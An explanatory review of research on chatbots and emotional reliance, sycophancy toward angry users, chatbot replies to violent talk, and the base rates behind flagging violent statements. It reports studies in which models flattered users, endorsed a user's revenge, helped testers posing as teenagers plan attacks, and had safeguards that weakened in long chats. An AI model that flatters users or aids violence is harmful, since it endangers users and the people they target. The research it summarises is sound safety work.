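Chatbots designed for mental health are a separate case. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is a randomised trial of an app for university students, who had to use it twice a week but used it about three and a half days a week on average. Loneliness fell and the sense of belonging rose, but only very slightly (standardised coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers have tested a growing number of such products for depression and anxiety but don't yet agree on how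 well they work in the long run.

Good results for therapy apps would only partly apply to ChatGPT or Claude. They show that people can benefit from talking to a program. But a trial tests one product, with its own exercises and safeguards, on people who came for that purpose. A general chatbot responds to whatever the user brings up, may agree too readily, and can change suddenly when the company releases a new model. For the same reasons, poor results for general chatbots are not evidence against a well-designed therapy app.

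### Do people stumble into emotional support?

In June 2026, Shi, Fang and colleagues argued in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people usually come to confide in chatbots by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions that a colleague has been unfair, receives a sympathetic reply and says more. The researchers compare this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task. They also argue that a good experience makes a person more likely to choose the chatbot next time and less likely to call a friend, a process they call path dependence.

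There is decent evidence that many people start confiding in chatbots by accident. Most of Vecchione's participants began this way, and Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community in which many users had not set out to find an AI companion. Others seek support deliberately. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes many people who turned to a chatbot when they were vulnerable or isolated and had too little support from others. Nobody has measured which route is more common.

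To study the habit of confiding in AI, Shi and colleagues return to the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose participants said at the beginning and end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those given personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those given impersonal prompts.

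The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, so a month of personal conversations probably caused the larger shift. But that group didn't stumble into personal conversations, because the researchers gave them a personal topic every day. Participants given impersonal prompts were the most like someone who uses ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, and their preferences barely changed. The best support for the claim comes from those who chose their own topics. Even there, Shi and colleagues don't show that the people who drifted into personal matters were the ones whose preferences changed. They also write that the chatbot had no special emotional design, although about a third of participants had a voice that Fang's team had deliberately made more engaging.

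Preferring AI is also different from depending on it. In the original analysis, the preferences of people given personal prompts shifted more toward AI than those of people who chose their own topics, yet the first group was less emotionally dependent at the end. The question about preference was also hypothetical, and no one checked whether participants actually called their friends less.

Other trials support a more modest version of the argument, that confiding leads to more confiding. In Kirk's trial, a month of emotional conversations raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 7.5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to it with each session.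 In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the third group, the chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. No group went without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

People can also break the habit. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. As the argument predicts, people who had used it intensively at first tended to disclose more and use it more for companionship later. But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using it. Those who remained most involved spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers measured involvement, time with others and well-being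 in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first.

### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Someone who writes to Claude after every argument with her sister relies on it, but that isn't necessarily a problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and accepts that it can be harmless or even valuable. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, pushes out other people or weakens the person's own judgement. The woman would be overrelying if she could no longer decide without Claude whether to forgive her sister. Harm is a separate concept, and means a bad result such as distress or a damaged relationship.

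The researchers turned these definitions into a list of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They applied the list to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing those that were purely role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm was visible in 10.5%.

The higher figure counts more than overreliance. The behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues recorded most often was sharing one's private life, which is simply confiding. The one that appeared in the most histories was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its experiences. The behaviours that best match their definition were rare. Five histories contained claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, five contained statements about not needing to talk to others, and one showed the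 user returning compulsively. As with ChatGPT's heavy users, the behaviours were concentrated in a few people, with five histories containing about 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise each of the 14 behaviours, and at least one set-up did so satisfactorily for 12 of them. Every set-up missed all the examples of the other two, compulsive return and not needing other people. There were only six such examples in total, so we can infer little about what better tools could do. But if a company tried to detect overreliance with software that flags private disclosures and misses compulsion, it would mostly find people who are doing nothing unhealthy.

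The figure for harm could be too low, because conversations don't show what users never mention, such as turning down an invitation, and many of the histories were short. It could also be too high for general chatbots, because people who choose a companion app are probably more inclined to form an attachment than people who open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. The percentages therefore don't apply to general chatbots, although the definitions do.

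### When a chatbot is withdrawn

Emotional reliance is easiest to see when users lose access to a chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, while others missed its writing style or had built their work around it. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again. The reaction shows that people can become attached to one version of a general chatbot, even when a more capable replacement is available in the same app. The number of people who felt this way can't be estimated from the protests, because users who didn't mind had no reason to post.

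In Phang and colleagues' November 2024 survey, users had already reported some distress at changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, with heavy users reporting slightly more than others. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users had also described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

Kirk's trial measured the same feeling in people who had not chosen to befriend a chatbot. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end of the month, 44% said goodbye to the chatbot. Some of this was surely politeness, but the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

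Most users would probably cope well without AI. In Zhao's trial, people who gave it up for two weeks were in no worse a mood than the control group and were slightly less lonely. But they had all agreed to do so for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't bear to lose their confidant would have refused.

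## Does venting to a chatbot calm anger or feed it?

People usually vent expecting to feel calmer afterwards. Experiments on hitting and shouting mostly contradict this expectation, but researchers have studied typing to a chatbot much less. People are surer that they are right after talking to a chatbot that takes their side than after talking to one that criticises them. None of the chatbot studies described below measured whether anyone became violent.

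### Letting off steam

Catharsis theory is the idea in psychology that venting reduces anger. It holds that anger builds up like steam in a boiler until a person lets it out by shouting, hitting something or telling somebody about it. Rage rooms, where customers pay to smash objects, are based on the same idea.

The psychologist Brad Bushman tested whether venting reduces anger in a 2002 study. He made students angry with insulting comments on their essays, supposedly written by another participant. Some students then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group didn't hit it at all. Afterwards, all of them could blast the supposed critic with loud noise. Those who had thought about the critic while punching were the angriest and chose the harshest blasts, while the control group was the least aggressive.

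*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Meditation, relaxation, yoga and other activities that calm the body reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82). The average person who did one of these activities was less angry than about 74% of the comparison group. Activities that raise the heart rate, such as running or hitting a bag, had almost no effect (an average reduction of 0.02, with an interval that included zero). Bushman concludes in *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger* that "there's not a shred of scientific evidence to support catharsis theory".

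In the larger review, jogging increased anger, while ball sports reduced it. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, a separate meta-analysis, found that exercise programmes lowered anger in children and adolescents by 0.64 standard deviations, though results varied widely across its 12 studies. That is about as much as calming activities reduced anger in the larger review. But calming activities worked less well for people whom researchers had just provoked, with a reduction of only 0.22 that was not statistically significant. Someone who opens ChatGPT straight after a row is more like these people than like a volunteer on a meditation course.

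The review also has little bearing on typed complaints. Kjærvik and Bushman searched for studies of writing and journaling, but the arousing activities they compare are physical, such as rowing, martial arts and punching. Typing "I could kill him" to a chatbot may keep a person worked up, or it may slow them down because they have to put the quarrel into sentences.

### Writing it down and going over it again

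Research on writing about feelings is more encouraging. In the standard experiment, which James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s, people write about something upsetting for 15 or 20 minutes on several days and, unlike chatbot users, get no reply. A control group writes about something trivial. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found a small average benefit (a correlation of 0.075).

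Some friends go over the same trouble together again and again, which psychologists call co-rumination. In a 2007 study, Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Children who co-ruminated more came to rate their friendships more highly, but the girls among them also became more depressed and anxious. The study was about worry and sadness, so it can't show that complaining together makes people angrier.

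Dwelling on things is linked to aggression, though. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined 171 studies of how people handle their emotions. Unhelpful strategies, which normally include rumination, had a correlation of 0.33 with aggression. Helpful strategies had a correlation of −0.09, which was no longer significant after a correction for bias in the published research. These correlations don't show that dwelling on things causes aggression, because aggressive people may have more quarrels to dwell on.

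People can use a chatbot in either way. Someone who types out a quarrel once and notices her own part in it as she types is doing something close to Pennebaker's exercise. Someone who returns to the same grievance every night and gets a sympathetic reply ending in a new question is closer to co-rumination. A friend who heard it that often would probably get bored or start to disagree eventually.

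### When the listener agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had ruled against the writer, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

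They also endorsed statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The median model took a clear position on only 1,432 of 6,560 statements, so outright endorsement was much rarer than 47% across all statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

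| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement rather than criticism | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply warm or machine-like | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In the live chat, the 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying a human wrote the reply changed the effect on these judgements.

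The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them humbler, or from both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounted for part of the gap, but it doesn't refute Cheng's result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures. Cheng and Lee worked on both papers.

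Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some used no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and more understood than those with the neutral one, but no more certain of their views. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

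In another of the team's studies, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough. This may be the more worrying result for an angry user, who might then not talk to a friend who would have told him to calm down.

Newer models still differ considerably in how sycophantic they are. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave ten models 20 real conflicts, half from work and half from r/rant, a Reddit forum for venting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the least sycophantic replies, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 gave the most. Replies to personal conflicts were more sycophantic than replies to work conflicts. The ten models also scored the replies, so the ranking depends partly on how they rate one another.

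In the same project, about 1,000 people rated replies that ranged from critical to gushing, and they trusted neutral or mildly supportive ones most. But when Ibrahim's team let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This may be partly because Yu and Rau's raters were reading about somebody else's quarrel, while Ibrahim's participants were talking about their own lives.

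### From anger to violent talk

Sycophancy is more dangerous when the user wants revenge. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all 133 and agreed that 82 did.

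The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind these messages in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%. They discouraged self-harm far more often, in 56.4% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The paper gives two rates for how often the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence, 17% in the main results and 33.3% in a figure caption. Even the lower rate about equals the rate of discouragement. In one case, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterwards.

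These rates don't apply to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues recruited people for whom something had gone wrong, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT. But the logs show that a model can respond to the emotion in a violent message and ignore the threat.

Researchers can test more models by simulating the user. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, wrote 2,160 scenarios based on 18 reported cases of harm, three of them involving homicide. In one, a teenager complains about limits on screen time and moves from venting to talk of removing obstacles. Each homicide conversation had five stages of growing severity. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. The table shows the share it rated as making harm less likely. Figures for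 the first four stages combine homicide with other crises, such as psychosis and addiction.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 (homicide only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 67.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9% | 48.5% | 21.8% |
| Euryale (made for role-play) | 26.0% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

GPT-5 did worst at the start, when the user showed only early distress. Most venting happens at this stage, and a calmer reply might do the most good then. The other three models got much worse at the fifth stage, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues attribute to safety training that doesn't carry over to extreme cases. But homicide was among the subjects the models handled worst overall, so the drop may come partly from the subject rather than the severity. The simulated user followed a script and sent the same next message whatever the chatbot replied,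 so the test can't show whether a good reply would have calmed anyone.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to users who already have an attack in mind. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the group's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

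The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said in IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* that users can move from "a vague violent impulse" to a detailed plan within minutes. The test shows that many chatbots would have helped with such a plan, but not how often angry people go on to seek one, because the researchers were posing as users and had decided in advance to do that. Companies have also released newer models since then.

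A chatbot can refuse to help and still handle the conversation badly. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) includes a simulated man who is furious that his girlfriend looks at other men and is considering violence. The chatbot tells him repeatedly that it understands his frustration, advises him not to take matters into his own hands, and says it cannot condone violence. He answers that it is useless, like everyone else. The replies don't encourage him, but they give him little reason to keep talking.

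### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, told Education Week (2025) that this can happen with any chatbot. He said companies find it harder to impose their guardrails the longer a single chat runs.

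This is plausible because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as on its training. After hundreds of messages in which it has agreed with the user, another agreeable reply fits the pattern, even if it would have refused the same request at the start of a new chat. Moore and colleagues cite research that found substantial changes in models' stated beliefs after only ten rounds of discussion.

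There is little evidence on violent talk. In Moore's logs, romantic messages and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over time, and that such messages may also have kept people talking. They don't report the same pattern for violence. In the MIT simulations, GPT-5's replies improved during the conversation, but each stage had only three to five user messages, while some of Moore's participants exchanged tens of thousands.

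*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested more recent models with simulated users who were thinking about suicide. Its examples include faulty replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro at the eleventh turn and from Grok 4.3 at the twentieth. These examples can't show whether faults become more common later in a chat. To find out, researchers would have to send the same violent message early in some conversations and late in others, then compare the replies.

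### What a good reply does

Suppose a user writes that he could kill his brother for what he said at dinner. In a good reply, the chatbot would acknowledge that he feels humiliated without agreeing that his brother deserves to be hurt. It would ask directly whether he is thinking of hurting his brother or expressing how angry he is. If he describes a plan, the chatbot would question it, encourage him to stay away from his brother for now, and direct him to help, such as a crisis line, or the emergency services if the danger is immediate. Some services can also end a chat automatically, which leaves the user without a reply.

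Each part has some support from clinical practice or related research. Moore and colleagues note that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, while indulging a violent fantasy may make things worse. Asking directly about suicide is already common practice. When a simulated teenage girl wrote that everyone would be better off without her, Claude Sonnet 5 asked at once whether she was thinking of ending her life or hurting herself, and GPT-5.5 also asked directly about her safety.

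Asking a direct question can also keep a chatbot from reading too much into a statement. Some people have unwanted thoughts that horrify them, and a reply that treats these as a plan could add to their fear. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model answer explains that such thoughts are common and treatable, and that a person who wanted to act on them probably wouldn't find them so horrifying. It then suggests a therapist who specialises in the problem.

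None of these studies randomly assigned angry people to different replies to violent talk, so they can't show that this approach works. They measured ratings of the chatbot's words, people's feelings and intentions, or letters of apology. Cheng's experiments come closest to testing the effect of questioning the user, since people were more willing to make amends after a chatbot disagreed with them. But those were everyday conflicts, and participants were also less inclined to return to a chatbot that had criticised them, so a furious user may close the app.

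A chatbot could also try to calm the user before discussing the quarrel. In Kjærvik and Bushman's review, calming activities delivered by a digital device reduced anger by 0.40 standard deviations. A general chatbot can easily guide someone through ten minutes of slow breathing, but the weaker results for people who had just been provoked suggest that this would help least when users are angriest.

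## What does a violent statement reveal about intent?

A violent statement on its own is weak evidence that its writer will hurt anyone. Violent thoughts are far more common than serious attacks, so most people who type such things have no plan. Many attackers tell somebody beforehand, but far more people say similar things and never attack. Signs of preparation are better evidence of intent than how violent the language is.

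### Violent thoughts in ordinary people

In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American undergraduates whether they had ever thought about killing someone. About 68% said they had, according to a research summary in *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*. The rate was as high as 79% among men and 66% among women, according to Iowa State University. In another study of students, *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb found that most such fantasies follow a frustrating or threatening encounter with another person.

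A question this broad covers even a passing thought in a traffic jam. In 2025 the psychologist Brian Hicks and his colleague Mark Ilgen asked 7,034 American adults a narrower one. In the past year, 3.3% had "seriously thought about shooting another person", according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers 1 June 2026* (2026). Another 4% had done so earlier in their lives. Together, the two groups represent more than 19 million people.

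The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people* reports that, of the people who had ever had these thoughts, 21% had told somebody and 8% had taken a gun to a particular place where they might have used it. That 8% would be about 1.5 million Americans. Half of those with these thoughts had an enemy in mind, and about one in ten had a current spouse or partner in mind.

*Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,555 people who had started primary school in Zurich in 2004. At 17, 20 and 24, participants reported how often in the past month they had imagined killing, injuring or humiliating someone. These thoughts became less frequent between 17 and 20, and young men had them more often than young women at all three ages. People who had many at 17 also tended to have many at 20.

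A team led by Manuel Eisner also found that young people who had experienced bullying were much more likely to have such fantasies, according to the University of Cambridge. Software that looks for violent language would therefore flag a lot of teenagers, some of whom are victims of bullying.

None of these surveys followed people to see who became violent. The psychologist David Buss ran a larger study of homicidal fantasies with 5,000 people, 375 (7.5%) of them murderers (University of Texas at Austin, 2005). That is a far higher share than in any ordinary population, so the study can't show how often a fantasy leads to a killing either. Homicidal thoughts may mean more in someone with a criminal record. Iowa State researchers found that offenders who had such thoughts were more likely to commit various serious crimes. A chatbot company rarely knows whether a user has a record.

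### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment is the practice of determining whether a particular person is moving towards a planned attack, and steering them away from it. It grew out of the US Secret Service's efforts to protect public figures. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, base it on the distinction between making a threat, which means uttering it, and posing one, which means having the intention and the ability to do harm. Many people who make threats never pose one, and some people pose a threat without ever making one.

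Someone who types "I could kill him" after a quarrel has made a threat of sorts but is probably not dangerous. Someone who calmly asks what time a former girlfriend's gym closes may be dangerous, even though the question contains no violent words. A company that searches only for violent language will overestimate the risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

Attackers of public figures seldom warn their targets. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) cites two studies covering 58 such attackers in the United States and Europe, none of whom had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Threats within families and relationships deserve more attention, because a direct threat predicts violence better the closer the two people are. Threat assessors call this the intimacy effect.

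The best follow-up of people who made threats is *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007), which traced 613 people convicted of threatening to kill in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for violence and 19 people, or 3%, had committed a homicide. That homicide rate was more than 100 times the rate expected by chance. Even so, only five of the 613 had killed the person they originally threatened.

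These figures can't be applied to chatbot users. For 60% of the group, the threat was a fairly minor part of more serious offending. Under Victorian law, the threat also had to frighten the victim. The victim then had to report it, the police had to lay charges, and a court had to convict. Each step filtered out people whose threats nobody had taken seriously. A message to ChatGPT has gone through none of these steps, and the person it concerns usually doesn't know it exists.

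### Leakage before attacks

Leakage means telling a third party about an intended attack. Meloy and O'Toole count diaries and journals as well as conversations, provided somebody could discover them before the attack. For months before he killed Robert Kennedy in 1968, Sirhan Sirhan filled his diary with statements that Kennedy must die, and he also told a refuse collector of his plan. A chat that a company can read would fit this definition, even if the user thinks of it as private.

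*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 that killed at least four people. The researchers searched court files, media reports, diaries and other public records for signs that the attackers had told someone they intended harm. They found such signs for 79 of the 170 (46.5%), including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools. Of the 79, 35 had spoken specifically of a shooting and 44 had talked about violence in general.

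People who had received counselling or had been suicidal before the attack were more likely to have leaked their intent. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is better understood as a cry for help than as a bid for fame. This is reasonable, but people who had received counselling had also talked to more professionals who might remember and report what they said. Some leakage may be missing from the records, so the true rate could be higher.

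Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, started with 370 shootings by 378 people and kept only the cases with visible warnings. Of the 175 attackers in those cases, 150 (85.7%) had leaked. If none of the excluded attackers leaked, the rate for all 378 would be about 40%, close to Peterson's figure. Most of the 150 had spoken to or texted someone they knew. Observers reported what they heard to the police in only 45 cases.

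A large minority of mass shooters tell somebody beforehand, but the share of people who say such things and go on to become mass shooters could be much smaller. Leakage researchers started with people who had attacked and looked back at what they had said. Meloy and O'Toole point out that the studies they reviewed had no comparison groups, so nobody had counted the people who said the same things and never attacked.

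Hicks and Ilgen's survey suggests that roughly four million Americans have told another person that they had seriously thought of shooting someone (21% of the 19 million who had such thoughts). Schildkraut and colleagues counted 378 mass public shooters in 26 years. Even if every one of them had told somebody, more than 10,000 people would have disclosed such a thought for each one who carried out a mass shooting. The ratio would be much lower for ordinary shootings, which are far more common.

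People who hear violent statements often have to judge whether the speaker means them. In 1966, a student at the University of Texas told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower. The psychiatrist did nothing, and five months later the student killed 14 people. The psychiatrist later explained that other students often said similar things. Although he misjudged this student, he may well have been right not to act on what the others said.

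### The base rate, worked through

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population before anyone considers an individual sign. The calculation below is an illustration that uses assumed figures for planning, detection and review.

Suppose that 900 million people use ChatGPT in a week, and that 900 of them, or one in a million, are planning serious violence. If software flags 95% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 855 planners and about 900,000 other people. Roughly one in 1,050 of the people flagged would be planning violence.

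Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation and keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 770 real cases and 9,000 false ones. Review has greatly improved the odds, but still only about 8% of the remaining users are planning violence. The two stages together have also missed 130 people who were planning violence.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. At each stage, the odds that a user is a planner rise by the share of planners kept, divided by the share of other people kept:

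odds after review = (1 ÷ 999,999) × (0.95 ÷ 0.001) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.086

Odds of 0.086 to 1 are a probability of about 8%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 90 planners, not 900 | 77 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| 9,000 planners, not 900 | 7,695 | 9,000 | 46% |
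| Software catches 50% of planners, not 95% | 405 | 9,000 | 4% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% of others, not 0.1% | 770 | 900 | 46% |
| Software wrongly flags 1% of others, not 0.1% | 770 | 90,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviewers keep 10% of false alarms, not 1% | 770 | 90,000 | 0.8% |

Catching more planners saves lives but hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even if the software caught all 900, the final share would be only about 8%. Cutting false alarms matters far more to people a company might wrongly suspect.

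The assumed number of planners is a guess, but it can be roughly checked. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, cites a global murder rate of 6.1 per 100,000 people in 2022. If 900 million ChatGPT users were as violent as the world's population, they would commit about 1,060 killings a week. Many killings are unplanned, which would make the number of planners smaller. But planning can take months, which would make it larger. In the 63 cases where Schildkraut and colleagues could tell, planning had lasted ten months on average. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower than 900, and it would be higher if planning a beating counts.

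The 95% catch rate is probably too high. Software can't catch people who type nothing about their plans, and Peterson's team found evidence that fewer than half of mass shooters had told anyone. The row with a 50% rate may be more realistic.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, but they probably aren't, because reviewers read the same misleading words. The harmless conversations that the software flags are the ones that look most like planning, such as a realistic thriller or a long revenge fantasy. Reviewers might correctly dismiss 99% of ordinary conversations but only 90% of these. In that case the last row of the table applies, and fewer than one in 100 of the remaining users is a planner. A second language model trained on similar examples would have the same weakness.

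Reviewers could judge intent better with evidence from outside the flagged passage, such as the rest of the conversation, earlier chats or a record of past violence. But gathering any of this means searching further into the private life of someone who is most likely harmless.

False alarms also repeat. If the software flags a crime novelist this week, it will probably flag them again next week, so the same people would account for many of the 900,000 weekly errors. This means fewer people are wrongly flagged, but a reviewer who sees a fifth flag on one account may mistake the repetition for escalation.

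The number of conversations alone would be a problem. Reading 900,000 of them at five minutes each would take 75,000 hours, or a week's work for 1,875 full-time reviewers.

### What the text hides

"I'm going to kill him tomorrow" can be a joke about a tennis match, a line of dialogue or a plan. A friend would usually know whether there is a tennis match, but a reviewer may not.

Even people who know the speaker can mistake a serious statement for a joke. Meloy and O'Toole describe a Finnish student who told his half-sister, after a school shooting elsewhere, that maybe he should do the same at his own school. She thought he was joking. In 2008 he killed ten people there. People can also joke about a real idea to see how someone responds, so calling a statement a joke does not rule out intent.

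Hyperbole is the easiest case, because nobody thinks a woman who says she could murder her husband for forgetting the milk is planning anything. Software that has learned from ordinary speech can recognise many such phrases. Intent is harder to judge when the anger is real, because the same exaggerated words then come with a named person and a history of quarrels.

Fiction and role-play can contain every sign of a real plan, including a target, a motive and a date. The user may have set up the story many messages earlier, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged passage won't know that. But a fictional frame doesn't prove that the content is invented. Some users present their own troubles as fiction, and a person who wants help with an attack has a reason to say it's for a novel.

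The intrusive thoughts that horrify some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can look even worse in writing. A new mother might write that she keeps seeing herself harm her baby, and repeatedly ask whether this makes her dangerous. Her message identifies a victim and describes a recurring violent image, but it expresses fear of the act rather than a wish to commit it. Reviewers who look only for violent content would badly overestimate her intent to cause harm.

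Psychosis can make a violent statement seem more or less dangerous than it is. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation* cites a study that found violent thoughts in about a third of young Americans at high risk of developing psychosis, and it distinguishes such thoughts from threats, plans and violent delusions. Most people with these thoughts won't act on them. But a user may sincerely believe that a neighbour is poisoning him and see an attack as self-defence. A reviewer may dismiss the story as fiction because it sounds impossible, even though the neighbour is real and may be in danger.

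People motivated by psychosis may also give less warning. In Peterson's study, the odds that these shooters leaked their intent were about a third of those for other shooters, after adjustment for other factors. In Warren's study, 57% of the convicted threateners who had previously been in contact with mental health services were violent again, compared with 36% of the rest. Many of the first group also misused drugs or alcohol, so the difference doesn't show that mental illness caused the violence.

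### Signs that separate planning from venting

Threat assessors consider what a person has done as well as what they have said. Fein and colleagues list interest in particular targets, practice with weapons, and following or approaching a target, among other behaviours. Meloy and O'Toole add that leakage varies in how specific it is about the time, place and act, which probably affects how well it predicts violence. The table applies these ideas to chats, using invented examples.

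| Sign | What would raise concern | What might explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | The user returns again and again to one real person | They live together and quarrel often |
| Means | The user has just acquired a weapon and links it to the quarrel | The user hunts, and mentions it separately |
| Timing | The user gives a date for the attack | The date is a court hearing that the user dreads |
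| Preparation | The user studies the person's routine or settles affairs for afterwards | The user is writing a story, or is seriously ill |
| Contact with the victim | The user has followed or confronted the person | They share children and have to meet |

No single sign is enough to show intent, because each one has ordinary explanations. A named target is especially weak evidence on its own, since people who vent nearly always vent about somebody. A combination of signs matters more. A man who is furious with his brother is venting, but if he has also bought a weapon because of the quarrel and waited outside his brother's house, he has started to act.

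In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who admitted having threatened violence between 2015 and 2020, to test which signs distinguish those who act. The strongest predictors of physical violence after a threat were preparation for an attack, a burst of activity connected with the target, and unrelated violence by someone with no history of it. Each roughly tripled the odds. Leakage was not among the strongest predictors, and people who had stayed peaceful also showed a fair number of warning signs.

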